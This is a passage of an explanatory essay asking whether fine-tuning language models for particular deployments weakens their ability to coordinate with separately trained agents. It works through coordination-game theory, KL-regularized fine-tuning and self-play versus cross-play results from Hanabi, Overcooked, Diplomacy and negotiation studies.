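# Does fine-tuning a model for one deployment weaken its ability to coordinate with strangers?

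## Strangers, conventions and specialized models

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting separately developed agents to make compatible choices when they first meet, without having agreed on how to play the particular game. It matters for language models because companies often train a released model further for their own use, and these fine-tuned models from different companies can end up dealing with the same matter.

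Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, tested a small case of this with driving. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on United States driving rules and another copy on Indian ones, then tested the two together. The models yielded to opposite sides, and coordination failed in 31 of 40 runs. Suppose two car companies had shipped these models, with no radio link between the cars. Each car would follow its own rule about which way to pull over, and nothing in its training would mark that rule as local. Two cars with the same rule, American or Indian, would get past each other, so the failure comes entirely from pairing cars with different rules.

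The driving example might reflect a general pattern, in which training a model for one deployment usually weakens its ability to coordinate with strangers, meaning partners it did not train with and has no agreement with. Or it might be a special case, because road rules differ by country and the training data taught exactly the rule that clashed.

### Games with more than one right answer

The two cars face a coordination game, in which the players gain by making choices that fit together and more than one combination fits. In the simplest version, two players choose between A and B, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical note on the habits people form with themselves, pairs this with a version in which the players must differ, as when one dancer steps forward and the other steps back. Symmetry breaking occurs when two agents in identical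 positions take different roles. It can be harder than matching because two copies of one fixed rule, given the same view of the situation, will do the same thing.

A dropped phone call is a familiar coordination problem. The two people fail to reconnect if both call back, because each gets a busy signal, or if both wait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the person who calls a payoff of 1, because the call costs money, and the person who waits a payoff of 2. Their interests conflict slightly, since each would rather the other called, but both prefer either arrangement to failing to reconnect, which has a payoff of 0.

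Coordination can also depend on agreeing what a signal means, as in Cat & Dog, a game that Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) use in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. One player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light without losing points. The partner sees only the light and guesses the animal, for a joint reward of +10 if right and −10 if wrong. "Light on means cat" works perfectly when both players use it, and so does "light on means dog". The player who sees the animal can also lose 5 points to remove a wall, so that the partner sees it too and they don't need a code. In the written reasoning from one failed episode, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used "light on means cat", while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 called the opposite code "the natural convention".

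Philosophers still mostly start from David Lewis's 1969 account of convention. For Lewis, a convention is an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Everyone in some population follows a regularity and expects the others to follow it. They have roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes, and they want everyone to conform so long as nearly everyone does. The convention is arbitrary because they would feel the same about some rival regularity if nearly everyone followed that one instead. Lewis also requires all this to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Critics have disputed virtually every part of the definition, and the common knowledge condition looks especially demanding for software. For AI agents, it is enough to keep the core idea that a convention is one of several equally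 workable ways to coordinate, and that it works because the others follow it too.

A convention in this sense needs a population that already follows it. Strangers facing a new game may not have one, but they can use what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point (also known as a Schelling point). A focal point is an option that people or models choose because it stands out and they expect others to choose it. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if the numbers match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, yet people often settle on 1, 50 or 100, which the payoffs don't favor over other numbers.

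A weaker but useful notion is a model's default, which is what it does when neither the prompt nor the payoffs settle the choice. A default need not involve any expectation about a partner. Two models that always answer 50 will match every time, even if neither reasons about the other. Models can also reason at length about what stands out and still fail to match because they arrive at different numbers.

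### Scores with copies and scores with outsiders

Self-play (SP) means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. It is the usual way to train agents for cooperative games. As *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) notes, agents trained this way coordinate well, but often through arbitrary conventions that only work among agents that trained together. Cross-play (XP) exposes this known weakness by testing an agent with separately trained partners.

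*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the zero-shot setting using the example of autonomous vehicles from several firms. The firms can agree beforehand on a general learning rule but not on how to handle particular road situations, and their agents get no time to adapt once they meet. In ad hoc teamwork, a related problem, an agent typically learns about its new teammates while playing with them. The paper also removed all shared labels from the problem, which rules out focal points that depend on names. Language models do have labels to use, because they read a description of the game in words. But companies that deploy fine-tunes have usually not agreed on a learning rule, so their models can have less in common than the original setting assumed.

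The score for a pair has to allow for roles, since an agent may do well as the one who signals and badly as the one who reads the signal. Write $J(i^1, j^2)$ for the expected joint return when agent $i$ takes role 1 and agent $j$ takes role 2. Then

$$\mathrm{SP}(i) = J(i^1, i^2), \qquad \mathrm{XP}(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(i^1, j^2) + J(j^1, i^2)\right].$$

In Cat & Dog, agent $i$ turns the light on for cat and agent $j$ turns it on for dog. Each scores 10 with itself, but when they are paired, the guesser is always wrong, whichever agent has the first role, so their cross-play score is −10. A third agent, $k$, removes the wall whenever it sees the animal but, when guessing, takes light on to mean dog and light off to mean cat. When $i$ and $k$ are paired, they score 5 with $k$ in the first role and −10 with $i$ in it, for an average of −2.5. Testing only one role assignment would give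 either 5 or −10.

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) puts the scores for a group of agents in a square table with one row and one column per agent. The mean of the diagonal is the average self-play score, and the mean of the other cells is the average cross-play score. The SP-XP gap is the self-play average minus the cross-play average. A small gap indicates that agents do about as well with unseen partners as with familiar ones, and a large gap suggests that they rely on arbitrary conventions from training.

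A small gap does not guarantee a good score, though. Two agents that always remove the wall have a gap of zero but earn 5, half of what they would earn with a shared code. Two agents that cannot play the game may also have a gap of zero. Wolski and colleagues guarded against this by setting a minimum self-play score and comparing partners only among the versions that reached it. Of their 22 versions of one training method, 11 did not.

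### How a model becomes a fine-tune

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining on a very large body of text sets these probabilities, and fine-tuning adjusts them, usually over several rounds. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that a substantial amount of fine-tuning for applications starts from models that their developers have already fine-tuned extensively. A company's fine-tuned model then carries the developer's defaults plus whatever the company's own training adds.

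In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts and the desired answers, and the model learns to imitate those answers as training makes them more probable, token by token. If every example shows a driver pulling over to the left, the model can learn to pull left, even if the trainer only meant to teach careful driving.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from people's preferences. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the usual sequence: supervised fine-tuning, then fitting a reward model to pairs of answers in which human annotators picked the better one, then reinforcement learning against that reward model. For mathematics and code, the score can come from checking whether the answer is right, an approach researchers call reinforcement learning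 with verifiable rewards.

Trainers often add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, typically the model as it stood before this stage. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The KL term averages, over the answers the new model gives, the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. The number $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. Lambert derives the exact optimum:

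$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Under this formula, the optimum keeps the reference model's relative odds between two answers that earn the same reward, so a default stays the same when the reward doesn't favor either option. If the rewards differ, the odds can change sharply. Suppose the reference model pulls left or right equally often and the reward for left is one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the optimum pulls left 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in favor of left. Real training only approximates the optimum, and it isn't guaranteed to preserve defaults that the reward doesn't affect.

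Most training on human preferences still uses the penalty, according to Lambert, but many developers of reasoning models have removed it to let the model explore further over long training runs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as an anchor to the base model and reports the argument that it is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning.

Specialization is training that raises performance in one deployment, with its own tasks, tools and partners. A tool schema declares the names, arguments and grouping of the tools a model may call. A harness is the software that presents the model with its tools, instructions and observations. The partners may well be copies of the model. Hayler and colleagues point out that providers may optimize a model to work well with other instances of itself inside a shared harness, which amounts to self-play.

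### Coordination, cooperation and skill

Both cars in the driving case were willing to give way, which is cooperation in the everyday sense, but more willingness would not have helped either car choose a side. Hammond and colleagues call this kind of failure miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to act together, and distinguish it from conflict, where the goals differ. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the contrast. Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Knowing the other player's choice in advance does not remove the temptation to defect, because defecting scores at least as well in either case. In a pure coordination game, that knowledge solves the problem.

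Task skill is also separate from the ability to coordinate with strangers. Each driving model could perform faultlessly in its own deployment, and testing it alone or with copies of itself would reveal nothing wrong.

The distinction also matters when interpreting experiments. The question here is whether fine-tuning makes a model less compatible with strangers even when it can still do the task and still shares the goal. A fine-tuned model may also do worse with a stranger because training made it less competent in general or less inclined to help, which would be a real but separate harm.

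### The argument for a hazard

The case for treating specialization as a coordination hazard rests on five premises.

1. *Strangers without a channel rely on shared defaults.* When agents can't talk and have no history together, all that can align their choices is what each would do or expect anyway. The premise covers focal points as well as unreflective habits.

2. *Specialization changes defaults.* On a narrow reading, training moves the choices that appear in the training data, such as which side to pull over to. A broader reading has it also moving choices that the trainer never thought about, in situations outside the deployment.

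3. *Different deployments change them in different directions.* Change alone is not enough, because if every fine-tune moved the same way the match probability (the chance that two agents, choosing independently, pick the same option) could hold steady or even rise. Aharon and colleagues describe the risk in question: models with different notions of what stands out may fail together although each is competent.

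4. *More and more differing fine-tunes meet.* This is a claim about numbers, both of distinct fine-tunes and of the occasions on which they have to deal with each other. Hayler and colleagues cite AI-assisted coding software such as Cursor, where agents built on models from different providers work together on code.

5. *Talk, protocols and prompts do not repair the mismatch.* Two agents might simply ask each other, an industry standard might fix the answer, or one line in the prompt might state the local rule. The premise is that in enough of the cases that matter these remedies are missing, too slow or ineffective.

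The conclusion is that as many companies specialize their models for their own good reasons, their agents fail to coordinate with each other more and more often. This conclusion depends on all five premises. If models with different fine-tuning seldom meet, the mismatch is real but hardly matters. If a prompt can reliably establish which convention to use, fixing the mismatch is a routine task for whoever connects the systems. Convention-robust training, which aims to keep an agent able to coordinate with partners whose conventions it has not seen, would break the argument at a different point by letting companies specialize their models without losing compatibility.

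## When does specialization make two models agree less?

Training for one deployment often narrows a model, so that it picks fewer options and picks them more often. This lowers agreement between two models when they narrow toward different options. Narrowing toward the same option raises it. In the number game, two models that spread their answers evenly over all hundred numbers match 1% of the time, and if both come to always answer 50, they match 100% of the time.

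### Self-match and cross-match

Suppose one model picks option $k$ with probability $p_k$ and another picks it with probability $q_k$. If they choose independently, both land on option $k$ with probability $p_kq_k$. Adding this up over all the options gives their match probability, or cross-match. For two copies of one model, the same sum gives the self-match:

$$\text{self-match} = \sum_k p_k^2, \qquad \text{cross-match} = \sum_k p_k q_k.$$

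With $K$ options, self-match ranges from $1/K$, when the model picks every option equally often, to 1, when it always picks the same one. Aharon and colleagues estimate the match probability for a group of people or models as the share of pairs that gave the same answer.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how often two different models can match:

$$\sum_k p_k q_k \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2 \,\sum_k q_k^2}.$$

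The two sides are equal only if the models have identical probabilities. If both models' choices are scattered, the limit on how often they can match is low. Narrowing their choices raises that limit but doesn't guarantee that they get near it. If one model always picks A and the other always picks B, the limit is 1, but they never match.

Expanding the squared differences between the two models shows exactly what they lose:

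$$\sum_k p_k q_k \;=\; \frac{\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2}{2} \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

In a game that scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the self-play score is the average of the two models' self-match rates, and the cross-match rate is that score minus the SP-XP gap. Narrowing raises the self-play score, so the cross-match rate falls only if the models move far enough apart that the gap grows by more than the self-play score rises.

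### What a reward does to a choice

The KL-penalized objective from the previous section makes it possible to work out how far a given reward moves these probabilities. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the optimum for one fixed prompt. Let $p_k$ be the reference model's probability for option $k$, $r_k$ the reward and $p'_k$ the new probability. The new probabilities have to add up to 1. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero for each option, with a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint, gives

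$$r_k - \beta\left(\log\frac{p'_k}{p_k} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0.$$

Since $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are the same for every option, solving for $p'_k$ leads to the formula that Lambert derived, with the scaling written out:

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k\, e^{r_k/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{r_j/\beta}}.$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats fine-tuning by RL with a KL penalty as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

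Suppose a base model chooses among three options with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two copies of it choose the same option 38% of the time. Company A fine-tunes the model with a reward of 1 for option 1, and company B does the same for option 2. Each reward multiplies the weight of the favored option by $x = e^{1/\beta}$ (here $x$ is a number, not the prompt). This factor is 3 when $\beta$ is about 0.91, and halving $\beta$ squares it to 9.

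| | No training | $x = 3$ | $x = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's probabilities | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 |
| B's probabilities | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.31, 0.56, 0.13 | 0.15, 0.79, 0.06 |
| A with a copy of A | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| B with a copy of B | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| A with B | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| A with the base model | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| B with the base model | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

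Both companies would see their own copies coordinate increasingly well, while the probability that A's model matches B's drops by half. If company B had also rewarded option 1, the two fine-tuned models would match 82% of the time at $x = 9$.

Fine-tune A also agrees with the base model more often than the base model agrees with itself, because company A rewarded the option that was already the most popular. Fine-tune B moved away from the popular option and now agrees less with nearly every partner. Whether specialization makes a model a worse partner therefore depends partly on what the unspecialized models do.

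Mild training in different directions can slightly increase agreement. The match between A and B first rises, to about 0.385 near $x = 1.3$, and drops below 0.38 only once $x$ passes about 1.63. Both companies reduce the probability of option 3, which neither wants, and for small rewards this outweighs their disagreement over options 1 and 2.

All of this assumes that the models sample their answers. If the companies instead set them to always give the most probable answer, A and B both answer 1 until $x$ reaches 5/3. Beyond that point B always answers 2, so the match probability drops from 1 to 0. A slow drift in the probabilities could then go unnoticed until coordination fails completely.

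### Rewards that don't care about the convention

Companies A and B each rewarded a particular option, but many rewards depend only on whether the task got done, and several conventions may achieve that. Suppose both companies reward options 1 and 2 equally and give nothing for option 3. The formula keeps the old odds of 5 to 3 between the rewarded options, so with a small $\beta$ both fine-tuned models choose them with probabilities near 0.625 and 0.375. The two models then match about 53% of the time, up from 38% for the base model. Specialization makes strangers more compatible here because both companies removed the same bad option and kept the base model's preference between the other two.

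GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, see this leftover preference as a defect because it keeps models from producing varied answers. Weakening the penalty doesn't help a rare good answer catch up with a common one. They propose raising the reward for rarer good answers until training aims for all good answers equally often. That is sensible for a company that wants variety, but it removes a preference that two strangers would otherwise share. With ten equally good answers, two models trained this way would match 10% of the time.

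Removing the penalty altogether is riskier for coordination. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimum then puts all the probability on whatever earns the highest reward. If two options tie, the objective doesn't determine how to divide the probability between them. Even with identical reward functions, company A's model could end up always choosing option 1 and company B's always choosing option 2. Both would earn full reward, but they would never match. A run that starts from the base model will probably favor option 1, but the objective doesn't require it. This matters in practice because many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty.

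### Narrowing in practice

Real models have narrowed in both ways. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak". Two answers drawn at random from that pool match at least 90% of the time. Parikh also tested versions of one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, saved at each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning made its answers less varied and raised the share matching the most common answer across all the models from 23% to 54%. Part of that increase came from the model learning to answer questions, but narrowing and agreement clearly increased together.

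In writing style, by contrast, models from different families have grown less alike on many measures. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared open-weight models from five families, with one release per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. On 17 of 25 measures of how far apart two responses are, responses from the same model moved closer together, while on 14, responses from different models moved further apart. Some of the largest increases were in how models end a response, which rarely matters to a partner. Differences in wording could matter if, say, two agents had to pick the same name for a shared file.

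Neither study tested fine-tunes made for a single deployment, and neither told the models that they had a partner to match. Together, their results make it hard to predict whether specialization will increase or reduce agreement, because a model can become more like others in which tree it names while becoming less like them in vocabulary.

### Prompts that nobody trained on

The formula applies to one prompt at a time. If company A trains on questions about which side to pull over to, the formula gives the ideal probabilities for those questions, but it doesn't determine what the model will do when it has to name a file or decide who speaks first.

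A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt can shift its answers to others. This wouldn't happen if the model stored its probabilities in a table with a separate row for each prompt. The formula doesn't give the size or direction of these shifts, so the figure of 0.18 for A and B is a prediction only for prompts like those that both companies trained on. Researchers have to measure how far defaults move on other prompts.

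Even on the training prompts, real training may miss the target, partly because the network may be unable to represent the ideal probabilities, as Korbak and colleagues point out.

### Three kinds of loss

The models discussed so far choose without reasoning about their partner. A model that does reason about its partner can fail in more ways, and we can't tell from a low cross-play score which failure occurred. Hayler and colleagues make this point about the Cat & Dog game, where an agent may signal wrongly because it reasons poorly about its partner or because it never noticed that the two had no shared code.

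Fine-tuning might only have shifted the model's default choice. Researchers can check by offering the model the same options before and after fine-tuning, without mentioning a partner, and comparing how often it picks each one. Aharon and colleagues use three instructions suited to this, taken from earlier experiments with people. Under "pick", the model chooses an option. Under "guess", it predicts what someone else would choose, and under "coordinate", it tries to match them. If only the default has shifted, the answers under "pick" change while the guesses stay accurate.

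The loss from a shifted default is also the easiest to repair. If fine-tune B, at $x = 9$, can identify its partner as the base model, its best strategy is to always choose option 1, regardless of its own preference. This raises the match probability from 0.32 to 0.50.

Fine-tuning could instead damage the model's reasoning about what a partner will do or expects it to do. Its choices under "pick" would then stay the same, but its guesses about its partners' choices would be less accurate, and asking it to coordinate would help less than before. Researchers need to record the guesses separately, because accurate guesses don't always lead to a match. If A correctly predicts that B prefers option 2, and B correctly predicts that A prefers option 1, each may switch to suit the other. If they always do this, they never match, because they have no shared expectation about who should give way.

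Finally, a fine-tuned model may match its partner as often as before in the first round but adjust less once it sees what the partner is doing. This shows up only over several rounds, as a steady first-round match rate and slower recovery after a mismatch. If two players have just picked different options and each switches to the other's last choice with probability one half, they match in the next round half the time, because a match requires exactly one of them to switch. A model that has learned never to switch does equally well with such a partner. But two models that never switch will never match after a mismatch, so researchers who test a fine-tuned model only with flexible partners would miss the problem.

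*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured starting and recovering separately. It recorded how often teams of agents made progress on their first step, and how often they made progress on the step after their first failure. Tests of a single choice can't detect whether agents have become worse at adjusting.

### When agents have to differ

In a game where the players must choose different options, the chance of success is 1 minus the match probability, which reverses the results in the table. At $x = 9$, two copies of A succeed 18% of the time, while A and B succeed 82% of the time. The SP-XP gap is negative because strangers do better than copies. For example, when two cars meet at a single-lane bridge, one needs to go and the other needs to wait. If one company trains its cars to go first and another trains its cars to wait, cars from different companies will pass each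 other easily, but two cars from the same company will both try to go or both wait.

Training also can't make two copies pick different options more than $1 - 1/K$ of the time if they draw independently from the same probabilities, because self-match is never below $1/K$. Yuan and colleagues apply this limit to two agents that have to divide eight targets between them. The agents avoid a collision with probability at most 7/8 on the first step, and at most 27% over the four steps that a perfect team would need.

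*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this reversal by pairing each of 13 models with a copy of itself and telling both copies that the other player ran the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 as a benchmark from standard game theory for players who can't communicate. Three of Google's smaller Gemma models scored above 0 when the players had to match, but below −0.5 when they had to differ. Size didn't explain the pattern among the open-weight models. Not all models had this difficulty, since the two leading commercial models in the test, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the benchmark in nearly all types of game.

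Having copies predict each other doesn't reliably solve the problem. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, agents predicted each other's next target correctly more than 90% of the time when both needed the same target, but only about 30% of the time when they needed different ones. Naming one agent Leader and the other Follower didn't help by itself either. With sampling randomness turned off, labeled pairs never finished a task that required them to split up.

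Pairs completed 99% of the tasks that required them to split up when a prompt had each agent decide whether a target needed both of them or only one, and then take the share that went with its role. The best prediction-based method reached 73%. Similarity helps again here because both agents have to work out the same division before each can take its own part. Yuan and colleagues note that agents with different styles of reasoning can arrive at different divisions. If the Leader and the Follower are different fine-tunes, and one lists the targets by distance while the other lists them by name, they may still go for the same target.

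## Agents trained with copies of themselves and tested with outsiders

Games played by agents trained in self-play provide the most thorough measurements of how much worse agents coordinate with strangers. These agents can coordinate almost perfectly with their copies but fail almost completely with agents from a second run of the same training program.

### How an accident becomes a convention

Suppose a learning program controls two players who each pull one of two levers and earn 1 if they pull the same one. If player 2 pulls lever 1 with probability $q$, lever 1 earns player 1 an average of $q$ and lever 2 earns $1-q$. For player 1, the advantage of lever 1 is therefore

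$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1.$$

At the start $q$ is 0.5 and neither lever has an advantage. But the program learns from a limited number of games, and in the first few the players may happen to match on lever 1 more often than on lever 2. The program makes rewarded moves more probable, so $q$ rises to, say, 0.52. Lever 1 now has an advantage of 0.04 for player 1, who starts to pull it more, which gives player 2 more reason to pull it too. Once both players pull lever 1 in 90% of games, its advantage is 0.8. Eventually they hardly ever try lever 2, and a player who does earns nothing because the other is still pulling lever 1.

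A second run of the program may start with a few lucky matches on lever 2 and settle on that lever. Agents from the two runs then score 1 with their own copies and 0 with each other.

Self-play can also lead agents to miss an option that strangers could have agreed on. Hu and colleagues tested a game with ten levers in which two players score only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Two strangers who know only the rewards can single out the 0.9 lever, because the other nine look identical. Self-play agents learned to use one of the nine, since a copy will always pull the same one and the pair scores slightly more than with the 0.9 lever. Strangers who each pick one of the nine at random average only about 0.11.

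### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The cards come in five colors and five ranks, and the team tries to build a stack of each color in order of rank, for at most 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint by pointing out all the cards of one color or one rank in another player's hand. The supply of hints is limited. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order, and the game ends when the lives or the deck run out.

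Because hints are scarce, a team does better if a hint conveys more than its literal content. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that means the partner should play the leftmost card. Any other color could have the same meaning, so agents from separate training runs can easily learn different codes. In one pair that Hu and colleagues examined, an agent hinted the fifth color to mean "discard your first card", but its partner interpreted the hint as "play your second card".

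Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading self-play method for Hanabi. The agents differed in network design or in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in a training run. They averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 with each other. The researchers then trained another 12 agents with an extra task, predicting whether a card was playable or safe to discard. These agents averaged about the same with their own copies, 24.09 points, but 17.65 with each other.

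These scores are out of date. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly equal self-play and cross-play scores for independent PPO, a standard training method that did very badly in cross-play in earlier papers. The main change was a larger entropy bonus, which rewards agents for keeping their choices random during training. In the lever game, this would keep both players trying both levers for longer, so a few lucky matches at the start would matter less. After training, the agents take the action to which their policy gives the highest probability.

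| Training method | Players | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (2020) | 2 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with card prediction (2020) | 2 | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Independent PPO, small entropy bonus (2025) | 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Independent PPO, small entropy bonus (2025) | 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| Independent PPO, larger entropy bonus (2025) | 2 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| Independent PPO, larger entropy bonus (2025) | 4 | 24.34 | 24.10 |

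So self-play does not inevitably produce a large SP-XP gap, even in Hanabi. The gap depends heavily on the size of the bonus, which developers might never think to increase because the smaller bonus gives slightly better self-play scores. But in Yokai, a newer cooperative game, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

All these cross-play scores come from agents trained with the same method, which real strangers may not share. Wolski and colleagues also varied the details of the code, as independent programmers might. They trained agents in Yokai with a method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. The agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version of the code and 4.85 with partners from other versions. Small programming differences therefore seem to matter little when all the agents use the same training method.

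Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club to play with a self-play bot that scored 20.99 with agents from other seeds. With people it averaged 9.15, and 85% of the games ended because the team ran out of lives. The players weren't experts, which explains some of the drop. But on the same decks, people averaged 15.75 with a bot trained by Other-Play, the researchers' method for avoiding arbitrary conventions, so much of the drop came from the self-play bot.

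### Overcooked with human partners

In a competitive game, an agent that expects a perfect opponent can only benefit when the opponent makes a mistake. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) points out that in a cooperative game, a partner's mistake can hurt an agent that expects perfect play. In the paper's example, an agent makes a choice that would earn the team 8 if the partner gave the best reply, but the partner does something else and the team gets 1, the worst possible result.

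The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish for 20 points, as many times as they can in 400 time steps. The researchers recorded people playing together in five kitchens and trained two models to imitate them, each on a separate half of the recordings. One model was the training partner for a "human-aware" agent, and the other stood in for a human partner during testing.

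The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves. With the human stand-in, they struggled to match even a plain imitation model, and the human-aware agent scored much higher. Sixty people then each played with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the human-aware agent beat the agents trained without human data, and in the other two it roughly equaled the best of them. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, possibly because people learned to work around a partner's habits, which the stand-in could not do.

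Some of these habits were easy to see. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so they waited for its soup while the human filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, each agent usually expected traffic to go in one direction, clockwise or counterclockwise, and kept colliding with people who went the other way until the human gave in. A default direction would have done little harm if the agents had changed course after the first collision.

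Forkel and colleagues have since found that a large entropy bonus brought separately trained agents close to their self-play scores in Overcooked too, although they did not test those agents with people.

### Diplomacy among human-like players

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. All players issue their orders at the same time. A unit can support another unit's move, but only if the support order exactly matches that move. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so two players who both want to attack a third have to coordinate their orders without discussing which unit will attack and which will support it.

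In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human games. It beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, which has no alliances, with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. For the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. If the agents did equally well, the single agent would average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%.

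DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, and SearchBot scored 1.1% against six copies of DORA. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced SearchBot, which combines a model trained on human games with one-step lookahead search. It ranked in the top 2% of human players on a popular Diplomacy website.

Differences in strength could explain some of these results, but not those from two DORA runs that differed only in random seed. Playing alone against six copies of the other, one agent scored 7.5% and the other 3.2%, both below the 14.3% that an equal share among seven players would give. If one agent had been stronger, it should have scored above 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that different runs may settle into incompatible ways of playing.

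The starting point made a big difference. When Bakhtin and colleagues began the same kind of training from networks that had learned from human games, their agent scored 36.3% among six SearchBots but only 3.2% among six DORAs. Reinforcement learning had made it much stronger and left it compatible with human-like players. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a later method that explicitly penalizes agents for departing from a model of human play. These agents predict human moves at least as well as pure imitation does, and they play substantially better.

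### When negotiators stop using ordinary language

The meanings of words can drift in the same way as those of levers and hints. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to bargain in English over a few books, hats and balls. Each agent knows how much every item is worth to itself but not to the other. After exchanging messages, each states the deal it thinks they made, and both score zero if their statements conflict.

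The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, then improved it with reinforcement learning. When they updated both agents, their language diverged from human language. The reward depended on the deal, so it didn't favor a word's ordinary meaning over a new one the two agents shared.

Lewis and colleagues dealt with this by freezing one of the agents. This breaks the cycle at its second step, because a frozen partner can't adapt to an accidental change in how the other agent uses a phrase. They also added an update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

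Even so, the trained agent overfitted to the frozen model it practiced with. It reached agreement with that model in 89.9% of dialogues, up from 87.9% before reinforcement learning, but its agreement rate with humans fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. The researchers attribute the drop largely to tougher bargaining. The agent tended to repeat the same demand, which worked on the frozen model, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. Differences over what words meant were therefore probably not the main problem.

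*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes another case of language drift, from work by Lee, Cho and Kiela. Their agents were pretrained to communicate in human language but drifted substantially from it once training rewarded only success at a non-linguistic task. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) notes that translating such private codes back into natural language remains unreliable.

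### A self-play result that carried over to people

The best evidence against expecting the same from modern language models comes from the same bargaining game. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on its own games, without freezing a partner and, in their main experiments, without using human dialogues. They also changed how much each player cared about the other's result. If the players' items are worth $X$ and $Y$ to them, player 1 receives

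$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y,$$

and player 2 receives the mirror image. With $\lambda = 1$ the game is fully cooperative, because both players receive the total. With $\lambda = 0$ each player cares only about its own items, but both still need a deal, so the researchers call the game semi-competitive. With $\lambda = -1$, one player's gain is the other's loss.

In each round, two copies of the model played 500 games. The researchers kept the dialogues with above-average scores, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process up to ten times. They then had the models play with people recruited online and collected 1,175 dialogues in all.

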